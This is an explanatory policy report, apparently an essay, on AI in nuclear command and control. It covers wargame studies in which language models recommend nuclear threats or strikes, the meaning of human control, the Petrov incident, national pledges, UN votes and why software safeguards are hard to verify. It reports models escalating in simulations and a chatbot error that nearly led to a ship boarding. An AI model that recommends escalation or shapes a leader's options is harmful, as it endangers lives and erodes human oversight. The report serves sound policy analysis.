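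Finding a suitable comparison for the models is also hard. Jensen and colleagues, Payne and Touchent did not have people play the same games, so nobody knows whether a nuclear option in 8 to 23 per cent of answers is more than experts would choose. The human teams in the wargames on cyber attack seldom used nuclear weapons, but their game was different. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) instead compares eight models with the recorded behaviour of governments in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. Historical comparisons are also limited, because no crisis between nuclear powers has led to nuclear use. Payne points out that the nuclear taboo may be weaker than it looks and may never have faced enough pressure.

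### Judging a planning aid

The methods of these studies are more useful than their percentages to an officer assessing a planning aid, because a military tool has its own instructions, documents and sometimes extra training. Scale AI's Defense Llama, for example, is a version of Meta's Llama 3 adapted for military planning. Jensen and colleagues advise testing each military system separately. Officers could do some of this testing themselves by asking the same question several times, rewording it and changing the country. If the recommendation changes when the facts have not, they should not rely on it. If it stays the same, the repeated answers are still not independent confirmation, because they all come from the same model.

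The choice of model also needs scrutiny. In Drinkall's 90 simulations of conventional conflict, Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. In nuclear planning, officers should look at threats as well as strikes, because the benchmark's models suggested nuclear threats far more often than nuclear use, and a threat may seem moderate when listed next to a strike.

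None of these studies can show how likely an AI in control of nuclear weapons would be to start a war. As far as the public record shows, no government has built a system in which a language model decides whether to launch, and any future system would use a different model, data and instructions from those tested. Fujimoto and Benz write that there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced model would make catastrophically escalatory decisions in military use. This applies to reassuring results too, so Claude's record of never choosing nuclear use in the benchmark is no evidence that it would be safe in command. The tests also end when the model makes its recommendation, while in a real crisis much would depend on whether the person who received it had the time, information and authority to reject it.

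## What "human in the loop" requires

Nuclear-armed states have mostly responded to these dangers by promising to keep a "human in the loop". The phrase comes from earlier debates about conventional weapons, where it has a fairly clear meaning.

### The Pentagon's definition

According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons adopted a definition under which a person is in the loop if the weapon requires "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says that the directive never required a human in the loop and that the phrase did not appear in Pentagon policy. Both can be right if the directive described such weapons without using the phrase.

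The directive did define an autonomous weapon system, as one that after activation "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2023). A 2023 revision dropped the word "human" but defined an operator as a person. The definition also covers weapons that an operator can override, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The Pentagon therefore counts a weapon with a person on the loop as autonomous.

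The easiest way to tell the arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The weapon does not fire | Perimeter, if the official in the bunker had to decide on launch |
| On the loop | The weapon fires, although the person could have stopped it | An automatic launch system that a duty officer can cancel |
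| Out of the loop | The weapon fires, and nobody can stop it | An automatic launch system with no means of cancelling |

A human on the loop gives less protection against mistakes with nuclear missiles than with air defences. An operator who sees an air-defence battery fire at the wrong aircraft can stop the next shot. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so a veto is useful only before the first launch.

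The Pentagon's definition for weapons assumes one operator who looks at a target and approves firing at it. In a nuclear strike, several people share that work. Planners choose the targets, often long beforehand. The president approves an option that may contain many of them, and the launch crews check only that the order is genuine. The definition also ignores where the president's information comes from. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, a talk to the Pugwash conference of scientists, Lin (2025) asked what would follow if the president were "informed only by screens driven by GPT". A human would still be in the loop under the Pentagon's definition, because the president would authorise the strike.

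Autonomous delivery systems would make the definition even harder to apply. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the National Security Council, imagines a president who approves "option 1A", after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and strike their own targets. No American nuclear delivery system works this way now. If one did, a single human decision would cover every strike, and lawyers could argue about whether the president had authorised "specific targets".

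### Narrow rules, broad rules and "meaningful" control

A narrow rule, like the one in the 2024 joint statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, requires only that a person decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Software could run warning, planning and communications as long as the president said yes or no at the end. A broad rule, like the one the United States adopted in 2022, also requires people to control every action critical to informing the decision and carrying it out, which would include those steps.

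What the broad rule requires depends on how one interprets its terms. "Informing" could cover a satellite image that software labelled months earlier, and "critical" could include or exclude that image. Keeping a human in the loop could mean that a person approves each output, or only that a person chooses the software and its settings in advance.

The history of the American sentence does little to settle this. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy at the White House, told ChinaTalk about proposing in 2021 that the government promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions. Pentagon officials found the idea strange, and McGuire thinks the sentence got into the 2022 review partly because the officials had more important things to argue about. McGuire also considers it "profoundly wrong" to summarise the principle as no AI in NC3.

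"Meaningful human control", a phrase from the diplomatic debate on autonomous weapons, has no agreed definition, but people who use it generally mean that the person must have enough information, time and authority to make a real choice. The narrow and broad rules cover which steps need human control, but not how good that control must be. A president who sees one option and has thirty seconds to approve it would satisfy the narrow rule, but few people would call that meaningful control. In a declaration quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, Nobel laureates ask for "meaningful and enhanced human control" of nuclear command and for longer decision times.

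Russia opposes writing the phrase into international agreements because international law does not clearly define it. Its 2024 comment to the United Nations dealt with military AI in general and accepted human control as an important constraint. The objection is fair, because two governments could sign the same text, build very different systems and both claim to comply. But Russia's own assurance that human judgment plays a "decisive role" in its nuclear affairs is just as hard to test. Russia also objects to "traceability" and "explainability", although these are closer to things an engineer could check.

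### Four test cases

The narrow rule permits all of the following uses, because a person still decides whether to launch.

If AI filters sensor readings before anyone sees them, nobody can consider the readings it discards, so the broad rule ought to apply. Requiring a person to approve every deletion, however, would forbid equipment the United States has used for decades, since older warning software also ignores readings below a threshold. A more workable requirement is that people set the threshold, can retrieve what the filter removed and regularly inspect a sample. They could probably manage this for the doubtful readings, since American command posts held an average of only about seven routine conferences a day in 1979 and early 1980. During an alert, meaningful control would also require that the crew can see unfiltered radar and satellite data.

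If an AI ranks strike options, the president can still pick the last one or reject them all, but the contents of the list can influence the choice. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran, which a nuclear strike on a city would end sooner and without further American troop deaths. Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent among those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent among those told it would kill 2 million.

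Later the participants saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but 40 per cent now favoured one or the other, so about 35 per cent must have chosen the smaller. Comparison with the worse option seems to have made the smaller strike look more acceptable. These were members of the public who had already answered once, and a president with advisers might respond differently. But the effect did not depend on false information, so software could influence a president in the same way just by choosing which options to show.

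To control the ranking, planners would need to know what objective the software used, see which options it had left out and be able to restore them. Vaddi suggests that AI might flag some targets to a president as mattering little to the political objective, or as already destroyed by other weapons. Planners could use reconnaissance to check whether a target had been destroyed, if they had time. The broad rule would leave an official to judge whether a target matters politically.

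A confidence estimate is harder to control because it looks like a plain fact. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, imagine an official who learns from a model that a launch is 94 per cent probable, when nobody can reconstruct the model's reasoning. As with a single alarm, the figure depends partly on the model's starting assumption about how likely an attack was. An officer who sees only the figure cannot tell whether it reflects the sensors or the state of diplomacy, or whether it already includes the radar report. Under the broad rule, somebody would have to accept or reject the estimate before it went up the chain of command, but that person would have real control only if they could see the starting assumption and the separate sensor reports.

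Finally, suppose that AI reroutes a presidential order that officers have already authenticated. The broad rule covers this because transmission is part of carrying out the decision. But requiring a person to approve each change of route might delay a genuine order, and too many links may be changing at once for anyone to follow. A person on the loop may be better here. Engineers would let the software choose the route but prevent it from altering the message, withholding it or changing its recipients, and launch crews would still check the codes. Congress has asked for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. Vaddi reads this as requiring commanders below the president to act too, which would rule out software that turned an order directly into a launch.

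An order to stop needs more care. The American commitment covers ending nuclear use as well as starting it. Even if humans made every decision, a bomber would carry on with a strike the president had called off if the software delivered the strike order and then sent the recall over a link that had failed.

### Stanislav Petrov

Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who want humans in the loop usually have someone like Stanislav Petrov in mind. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a command centre outside Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported, with its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Procedure required Petrov to report an attack immediately. Instead he telephoned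 army headquarters and reported a malfunction. According to Nazir and Imtiaz, the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as a missile in flight.

In the fuller account, Petrov contacted his superiors but reported a fault, though some retellings say he kept the alert from them. In interviews decades later, he said he had been far from certain that the alarm was false. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and radar operators had told him they saw nothing.

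Petrov had a few minutes to think about a single alarm. Getto (2026), in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, asks what Petrov would have done with dozens of high-confidence alerts, each requiring a response. Nazir and Imtiaz favour a design called "default-to-delay", in which unusual readings slow the system down instead of speeding up the alert. This would give future officers some of the time Petrov had, but it would also give an attacker a reason to produce unusual readings just before a real strike.

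Petrov could also compare the satellite warning on his screen with the radar reports and with his own idea of what an American first strike would look like, neither of which came from the satellites. The radars' failure to detect any missiles was weak evidence of a false alarm at first, but it grew stronger with every minute in which real missiles would have been climbing into view. If one program had combined the satellite and radar data into a single score, he would have had much less to compare.

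He also knew a good deal about the system. Getto notes that it was new and untested, and Nazir and Imtiaz write that he understood how the satellites worked and that they could fail. An officer who relied on a learned model would need similar knowledge of when it tends to go wrong. That could be harder to keep in mind after the model had been right every night for years.

Petrov doubted the alert largely on his own initiative, since his orders did not provide for it. By his own account, the army later reprimanded him over his logbook. People may need more encouragement than he had to admit uncertainty when a machine offers an answer. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), access to AI nearly eliminated participants' willingness to decline hard questions, even though the researchers had chosen questions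 that the AI got wrong. A command system could give officers an explicit option to report "cannot confirm", so that admitting uncertainty depends less on one person's nerve.

People often conclude too much from Petrov's story. Nazir and Imtiaz think retaliation would have been almost certain if he had reported an attack, but his superiors would have had the radar data and perhaps doubts of their own, so nobody knows what they would have done. Every warning of a nuclear attack so far has also been false, so an officer who dismissed them all without checking the evidence would have been right every time. One correct dismissal therefore cannot show that people are good at telling a real attack from a false alarm.

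People have also made things worse in many cases. In 1979 someone let a training tape into the live American warning system. The Soviet operators of VRYAN selected data that confirmed their fears. *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* describes how biases and emotions can distort leaders' decisions and make escalation more likely. Because people are fallible, the Nobel laureates want at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. In the United States that would require ending the president's sole authority.

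### Why a formal role may not be enough

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), Saltini and Pan argue that a promise of human control creates "a false sense of security". They propose judging a command system by the probability that it leads to an accidental launch, whatever roles people and machines play in it. They borrow this method from nuclear reactor regulation. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of a reactor's operation, and engineers estimate such risks by tracing how one failure could lead to another.

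For nuclear command, the sequence might begin with AI inventing data about a threat. Backup systems might correct the data, or officers might check the original sensor readings. If both fail, the false data reach the leaders. The table applies this sequence to three hypothetical systems. In each, the AI produces false threat data once every ten years, and leaders launch in response to one in every 100 false warnings they receive.

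| System | Backup misses the error | Officers miss it too | Yearly chance of accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers check the sensors carefully | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| Officers often accept what the software reports | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 200,000 |
| They often accept it, and the backup tends to repeat the error | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4,000 |

All three systems have a human in the loop, yet the last is 2,500 times as dangerous as the first. Saltini and Pan suggest a limit of one accidental launch in ten million years, which even the first system only just meets.

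Nobody has real numbers to put in the table, which weakens this approach. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method copes poorly with human and organisational failings, which matter most here. They also accept that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, but argue that trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a bare promise guarantees. However, a limit that nobody can measure is no easier to verify than the promise. The method may be more practical as a way to make designers write down what the officer's check consists of and how it could fail.

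Shanahan is concerned about unacknowledged AI outside the nuclear command system, including in conventional sensors. In a crisis, leaders may have no time to find out what that AI has influenced, so Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

An incident in the spring of 2026 resembles what Shanahan fears, although it did not involve nuclear command. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), an intelligence report that circulated in the American military during the war with Iran described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship, and Keating notes that aircraft were already in the air. Officials then found that a chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo.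 One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report had "almost started a war" (*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, The Straits Times, 2026).

People wrote the report, passed it on, planned the operation and then called it off, so the incident is evidence that human control can fail and that it can also work, if late. CNN's account does not explain how the error came to light. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs wargames at Stanford, told Keating that bad analysts had always failed to explain where their information came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source. Petrov knew which satellite system had produced the output he was looking at.

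Slovic and Lin worry that officials could misjudge a crisis even with accurate information. In their hypothetical exercise, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and an uncertain, worried official interprets the movement as a threat. They also point to "psychic numbing", people's failure to feel much more concern as a death toll rises from thousands to millions. Better data does not cure this, and they want institutions that protect leaders from their own worst impulses. Their survey did not involve AI, so it shows a weakness people already have. A plausible prediction is that AI would make this weakness worse by producing alarming information faster than people can absorb it.

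### The case for a simple rule

The strongest practical argument for the narrow rule is that rivals can agree on it. Vaddi recalls that the United States worked for a couple of years to get one sentence from China, and that the same sentence finally appeared in both countries' accounts of the meeting. Vaddi would not call it an agreement, but thinks it shows a shared intent. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) proposes extending the rule to all nuclear-armed states, through unilateral statements if they cannot agree on a joint one. Negotiators would find it much harder to agree on a rule about sensor filters or planning software, because each side would have to reveal how its command system works.

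McGuire argues that the United States gives up little by following the rule and leaving the first decision to the president, whereas removing people would add substantial risk for minimal benefit. McGuire thinks Russia's position is different, because Moscow trusts its chain of command less. The rule would not be worth much unless it bound Russia in particular, and outsiders would have no simple way to check whether Russia was complying.

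Critics can reply that a ban on automatic launch is easy to accept because it forbids something few governments want to do. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Singer argues that fear of AI launching weapons draws attention away from more realistic threats. The ban may also cover less than it appears to. McGuire expects that once nuclear weapons had been launched, leaders would delegate many decisions and might let AI make some of those about further nuclear use. The ban is still worth having, provided nobody treats it as permission for everything it doesn't forbid.

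One argument against requiring a human at every step is that a machine may make fewer mistakes. Vaddi thinks AI could detect an attack faster and perhaps more accurately, which might give a president more time for a prudent decision. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, compares this with self-driving taxis, which he now trusts more than an average driver. But developers can count a taxi's crashes over millions of journeys, and no comparable record exists for judging whether a nuclear attack is under way. The comparison works better for narrower tasks, such as routing messages or checking whether a target is still standing, where engineers can measure and compare the errors of people and software. Vaddi agrees that software will probably do much intelligence work better than a sleep-deprived young analyst, but he regards the decision to use nuclear weapons as inherently political. A president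 has to judge what the war is for and whether the other country's people would go on fighting, and a more accurate warning system would not determine either.

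## Government commitments to human control and proposals to enforce them

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's collection of their statements lists none from Israel or North Korea. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and a promise about how it controls them would imply that it has them.

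### What each government has promised

Several of the statements come from conferences on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear powers and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. The table groups the statements by the steps they cover. "Policy" means that the government can change its position without anyone else's consent.

| Statement | Decisive words | What people must control | Legal force |
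|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper for the NPT conference, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Informing the decision and carrying it out | Joint political commitment |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | "all actions critical" to decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use | The same, including orders to stop | Policy |
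| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | a human in the loop "in all cases" | The same | Policy |
| French report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Refers back to the August 2022 paper | Informing the decision and carrying it out | Policy |
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the decision | Law, but only as a statement of policy |
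| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision | Joint political statement |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | The decision | Policy |
| Pakistan, submission to the UN | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision | Support for a principle |
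| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | human judgment plays a "decisive role" | Not specified | Policy |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Not specified, and not only nuclear weapons | Policy |

Section 1638 is the only one of these commitments with a basis in law. Congress declared that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of positive human action, but it did not ban any use of AI or set a penalty. The statement applies only to carrying out a president's decision, not to the information the president uses to make it.

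The Trump administration kept the broader American pledge in May 2026 but replaced "all actions critical" with "in all cases". This may only be redrafting, but a lawyer could argue that the old text required a person at every critical step, while the new one requires only one person somewhere in the process.

Most of the statements do not specify which person must have control. Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy is more specific than most, promising "human political control" at all times, and Russia's report mentions strict oversight by the highest military and political leaders. The Biden-Xi statement would permit a system like Perimeter as long as the officer in the bunker made the decision. It would also permit a president to pre-delegate launch authority to dozens of commanders.

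China's position rests largely on that joint sentence, since its white paper deals with weapons in general. In its submission, Pakistan supports a principle and urges others to endorse it, which is slightly weaker than a promise. Pakistan also endorsed the *Blueprint for Action*, the outcome document of a 2024 summit in South Korea, which repeats the broad wording of the 2022 paper. Russia had made no public commitment when Schwartz and Horowitz published their survey experiments in 2025. Its report to the 2026 conference is the closest it has come to making one, though the report describes, without detail, what Russia says it already does.

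Even the broad pledge allows many uses of AI. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission and help it interpret vast data streams, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The government repeated its pledge two months later. The two statements are compatible if people properly review what the software produces, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

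### Votes at the United Nations

States without nuclear weapons have tried to turn these separate statements into a common standard. Their main success is the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which passed on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution is not legally binding, but in it the Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that contain AI. The Assembly urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice and that rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also invites them to tell other governments how they are doing so, as far as national security allows.

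No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves. But in July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice or enforce it.

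The United States, Britain and France objected that the resolution did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. The resolution indeed mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification. China gave a similar reason for abstaining. Pakistan complained that the resolution left out dangers beyond command systems and overlooked differences in how states run those systems and how much they disclose.

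The lack of a paragraph about benefits seems a weak reason for three governments to vote against a principle they had announced themselves. RSIS suspects that the nuclear powers wanted to avoid the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. The resolution also covers whole systems, while the three governments' own pledge in the 2022 paper covers only critical actions. Read literally, the resolution calls for human oversight even when software switches a message from one radio link to another.

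The Assembly also passed a more general resolution on military AI, by 167 votes to 5 according to the United Nations. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but opposed this one, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that this objection concerned the general resolution, not the nuclear one. Still, it suggests that the present administration would oppose a proposal for international inspectors.

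### Three conferences in 2026

The NPT's members met for four weeks in spring 2026 and, for the third conference in a row, failed to agree on a final document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. The failure apparently had little to do with AI. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes it to references to Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted on.

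The news site InDepthNews reports that negotiators had already dropped all language on AI in nuclear command from the final draft. If so, adopting that draft would not have helped much either. Russia told the conference that human judgment was decisive in its own nuclear affairs, but InDepthNews reports that it alone had opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts.

Support has also weakened at the summits on responsible military AI that produced the *Blueprint for Action*. The United States endorsed the blueprint in 2024. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 states signed a declaration, but the United States and China refused, according to RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026).

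On 4 December 2026, a UN conference of the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of all weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

### Talks between the United States and China

Direct talks between Washington and Beijing have gone further, though few of the results concern nuclear weapons. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but no discussions had followed by early May 2026. Later in May, the two presidents met in Beijing and agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in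 China and the U.S* (2026).

Xi visited the White House in September. In its account of the meeting, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to hold its next exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese account included the sentence "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, sees this as similar to the 2024 statement. The new sentence is broader because it applies to all AI, but it therefore adds nothing specific about nuclear decisions.

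Neither the dialogue nor the channel includes a means of verification or enforcement. Lonergan therefore judges them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and may prevent accidental escalation. In mid-November, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

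Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that governments might agree more easily on AI in nuclear weapons than on other questions about AI or nuclear weapons. The 2024 statement is some evidence for this, though it required little of either side.

### Why software is hard to verify

Inspectors can count missiles because missiles are large and slow to build. A new silo takes months to dig, and satellites can photograph it. However, a programmer can remove a request for human approval in minutes, and the computer will look the same afterwards.

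If two governments let each other's inspectors examine their launch software, the inspectors could read the code and record its cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program. On a later visit, they could check that the fingerprint still matched. They would then know that one program on one computer had not changed, but not whether officers had plugged in a second computer since the last visit or whether the person who approves a launch has time to think. A learned model would get a new fingerprint each time its developers retrained it, and its code would not explain its behaviour in any case. Inspections would also show a rival how the command system works and where an intruder might get in, so it is hard to imagine any nuclear-armed government agreeing to them.

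A physical barrier is easier to inspect than software. If a launch circuit stays open until two people turn keys, an inspector can see the gap in the circuit. Such inspections would help verify a ban on automatic launch at fixed sites, but they would not cover the warning that led to a launch order.

Opponents of AI arms control see the lack of verification as decisive. NIPP (2026), an American think tank, argues that China wants such agreements because it intends to cheat, while American law would make the United States comply. It compares this with Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements. NIPP's objection is stronger against promises that governments have more to gain from breaking. It is fairly weak against a ban on automatic launch, because a secret automatic launch system would deter nobody and might cause an accident, though a government could still want one as insurance against losing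 its leaders. It is much stronger against a ban on decision-support systems, because secret targeting or planning software could bring a real advantage in war.

### Bans, warnings and shared definitions

The most detailed recent proposal appeared in September 2026 in *Advancing human control of military AI*, published by Brookings, a Washington think tank. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wrote the American half, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote the Chinese half. Both have taken part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Neither government has publicly endorsed their ideas, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

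Jiang would ban AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command, energy, finance or healthcare systems. Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyber attacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Both would restrict autonomous attacks because a program might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell whether the rival government had ordered the attack.

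The same uncertainty makes these bans difficult to enforce. A country that finds an intruder in its command network may eventually identify where the attack came from, but it is unlikely to be able to prove that no human approved it. Violations of a ban on all cyber attacks against nuclear command would be easier to prove, because the victim would need to show only who was responsible. The wider ban would also address more of the danger, because it would cover attacks that humans decide to make. In Schneider and colleagues' wargames, most teams that could attack the enemy's network did so once the enemy had invaded. Governments would probably resist the wider ban because it would take away an option they may want in a war.

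Jiang proposes a military hotline for situations in which one country's defensive software responds automatically to suspicious activity, the other country's software treats the response as an attack, and the exchange escalates before anyone understands it. A message over the hotline that the first action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation could persuade the other government to wait.

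The obvious difficulty with a hotline is speed. In February 2023 Chinese officials did not take calls from their American counterparts about the Chinese balloon over the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says no one in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. In an automated exchange that lasts minutes, a hotline is of little use unless duty officers can send a first message without waiting for approval. The two governments could write and approve a few standard messages in advance, so that an officer would only have to choose one.

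Governments can only partly verify notifications of incidents. The recipient can compare a message with its own sensor data and network logs, and over the years it can learn whether the sender tends to be truthful. It will not learn of an incident that the other side conceals unless its own systems detect it. An attacker might report a deliberate intrusion as an accident to gain time. If the threshold for reporting is too low, officers will stop paying attention to the messages, and if it is too high, the line will never be used before a crisis.

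Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. The experts' experience shows that agreeing on one could be slow. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the American and Chinese teams wrote parallel glossaries so that each could understand what the other meant. By October 2025 they had not agreed on a joint one, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025). The Chinese experts had begun to define meaningful human control, but the American glossary did not include the term.

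A definition of human control would determine what counts as a violation, even though a definition cannot itself be verified. It would be most useful if it described things that people could observe. For example, engineers could test whether a system follows a rule against treating silence as approval, at least within their own country, whereas "adequate time for deliberation" is open to dispute. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls more generally for agreements that turn the political principle into operational safeguards.

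### Reviews that each country can carry out alone

Governments can do much without an agreement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed state to conduct a fail-safe review that takes account of AI. Such a review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of how a country's nuclear systems might lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

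Such a review would probably begin by listing where AI contributes to warnings and assessments, because officials may not know every place it does. The reviewers would then trace each output to the people who use it and ask what would happen if it were wrong. They could test their answers on a copy of the system, for instance by feeding it a simulated attack like the one in 1979 and checking whether the crew could still reach independent sensor data.

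AI makes nuclear command and control systems harder to review. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, earlier reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central and that adequate testing is possible. All three assumptions may no longer hold. Few people are qualified to conduct a new review, because the developers of advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations and many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI. A review team would need both kinds of expert, and the developers would need access to highly classified material.

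Periodic reviews can also be too infrequent to keep up with software updates. If a country held a review every five years and its supplier updated the software every month, the reviewers would examine one version in 60. A risk assessment before a command adopted a tool or a major update could cover the others. The tool's sponsors would have to describe how an error might spread from it to a launch decision, name the check that should stop the error and explain why that check would still work under pressure. Saltini and Pan's numerical limit on accidental launch would be one standard for approval, though most of the numbers needed to apply it are missing. Hays's risk classes would be easier to apply, provided the assessors classed each tool by where its output ends up.

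Other countries could not verify a review's findings, which would be classified. They could see whether a government had announced a review, who led it and which functions it covered, and they could compare its methods with those of their own reviewers. This is limited evidence, but verification matters far less for a review than for a ban, because a review reduces the chance of an accidental launch whether or not a rival trusts it.

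The best argument for unilateral measures is that they need no treaty or trust and expose no secrets to an enemy. One objection is that they give away something a government could have traded. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) argued that earlier American, British and French pledges had made a joint promise less attractive to China, because Washington seemed to be asking for a commitment in return for one it had already made. Xi agreed to the joint statement about four months later, so the earlier pledges did not prevent it, although they may help explain why CNAS describes "a year of grinding diplomacy" beforehand. A government also gives up little bargaining power by improving its own safety checks, since it would want them whatever its rivals did.

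### The case for ambiguity

Some of the vagueness in these commitments serves a purpose. If a government published a list of the steps that depend on a person, an enemy would learn whom to kill or which link to cut to prevent retaliation. The United States refuses to reveal whether it would launch on warning for a similar reason. Loose wording also allows governments with very different command systems to agree to the same text. Pakistan's complaint about the UN resolution suggests that more exact wording would lose the support of some of them.

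Vagueness also carries risks, because governments tend to fill gaps in their knowledge of a rival with pessimistic guesses. If American planners suspect that a Russian computer can order a launch, they have to allow for that in a crisis, perhaps by striking the command system first.

A government can be exact about some things and silent about others. If it promises that no machine can start a launch, an enemy learns almost nothing about its sensors, its communication routes or the people who would take over if its leaders died. Promises about warning software are more difficult, because an enemy might learn from the details how to deceive it. A government could still announce that its crews always have access to unfiltered radar and satellite readings without disclosing where the data go or how the software sorts them. No statement in the table promises such access.

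## Whether officers trust machine advice too much or too little

Even if a government guaranteed its warning crews access to unfiltered radar and satellite readings, the crews would still have to decide when to check those readings and when to accept the software's report. Researchers have only recently begun to test how military people make that choice. The experiments described here involve aircraft, rifles and air strikes, and none involves a nuclear warning.

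### Two opposite errors

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output that is accurate enough to rely on. Calibrated trust is relying on a system about as much as its accuracy in the current conditions warrants.

| | Officer follows the advice | Officer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Possible algorithm aversion |
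| Advice is wrong | Possible automation bias | Correct rejection |

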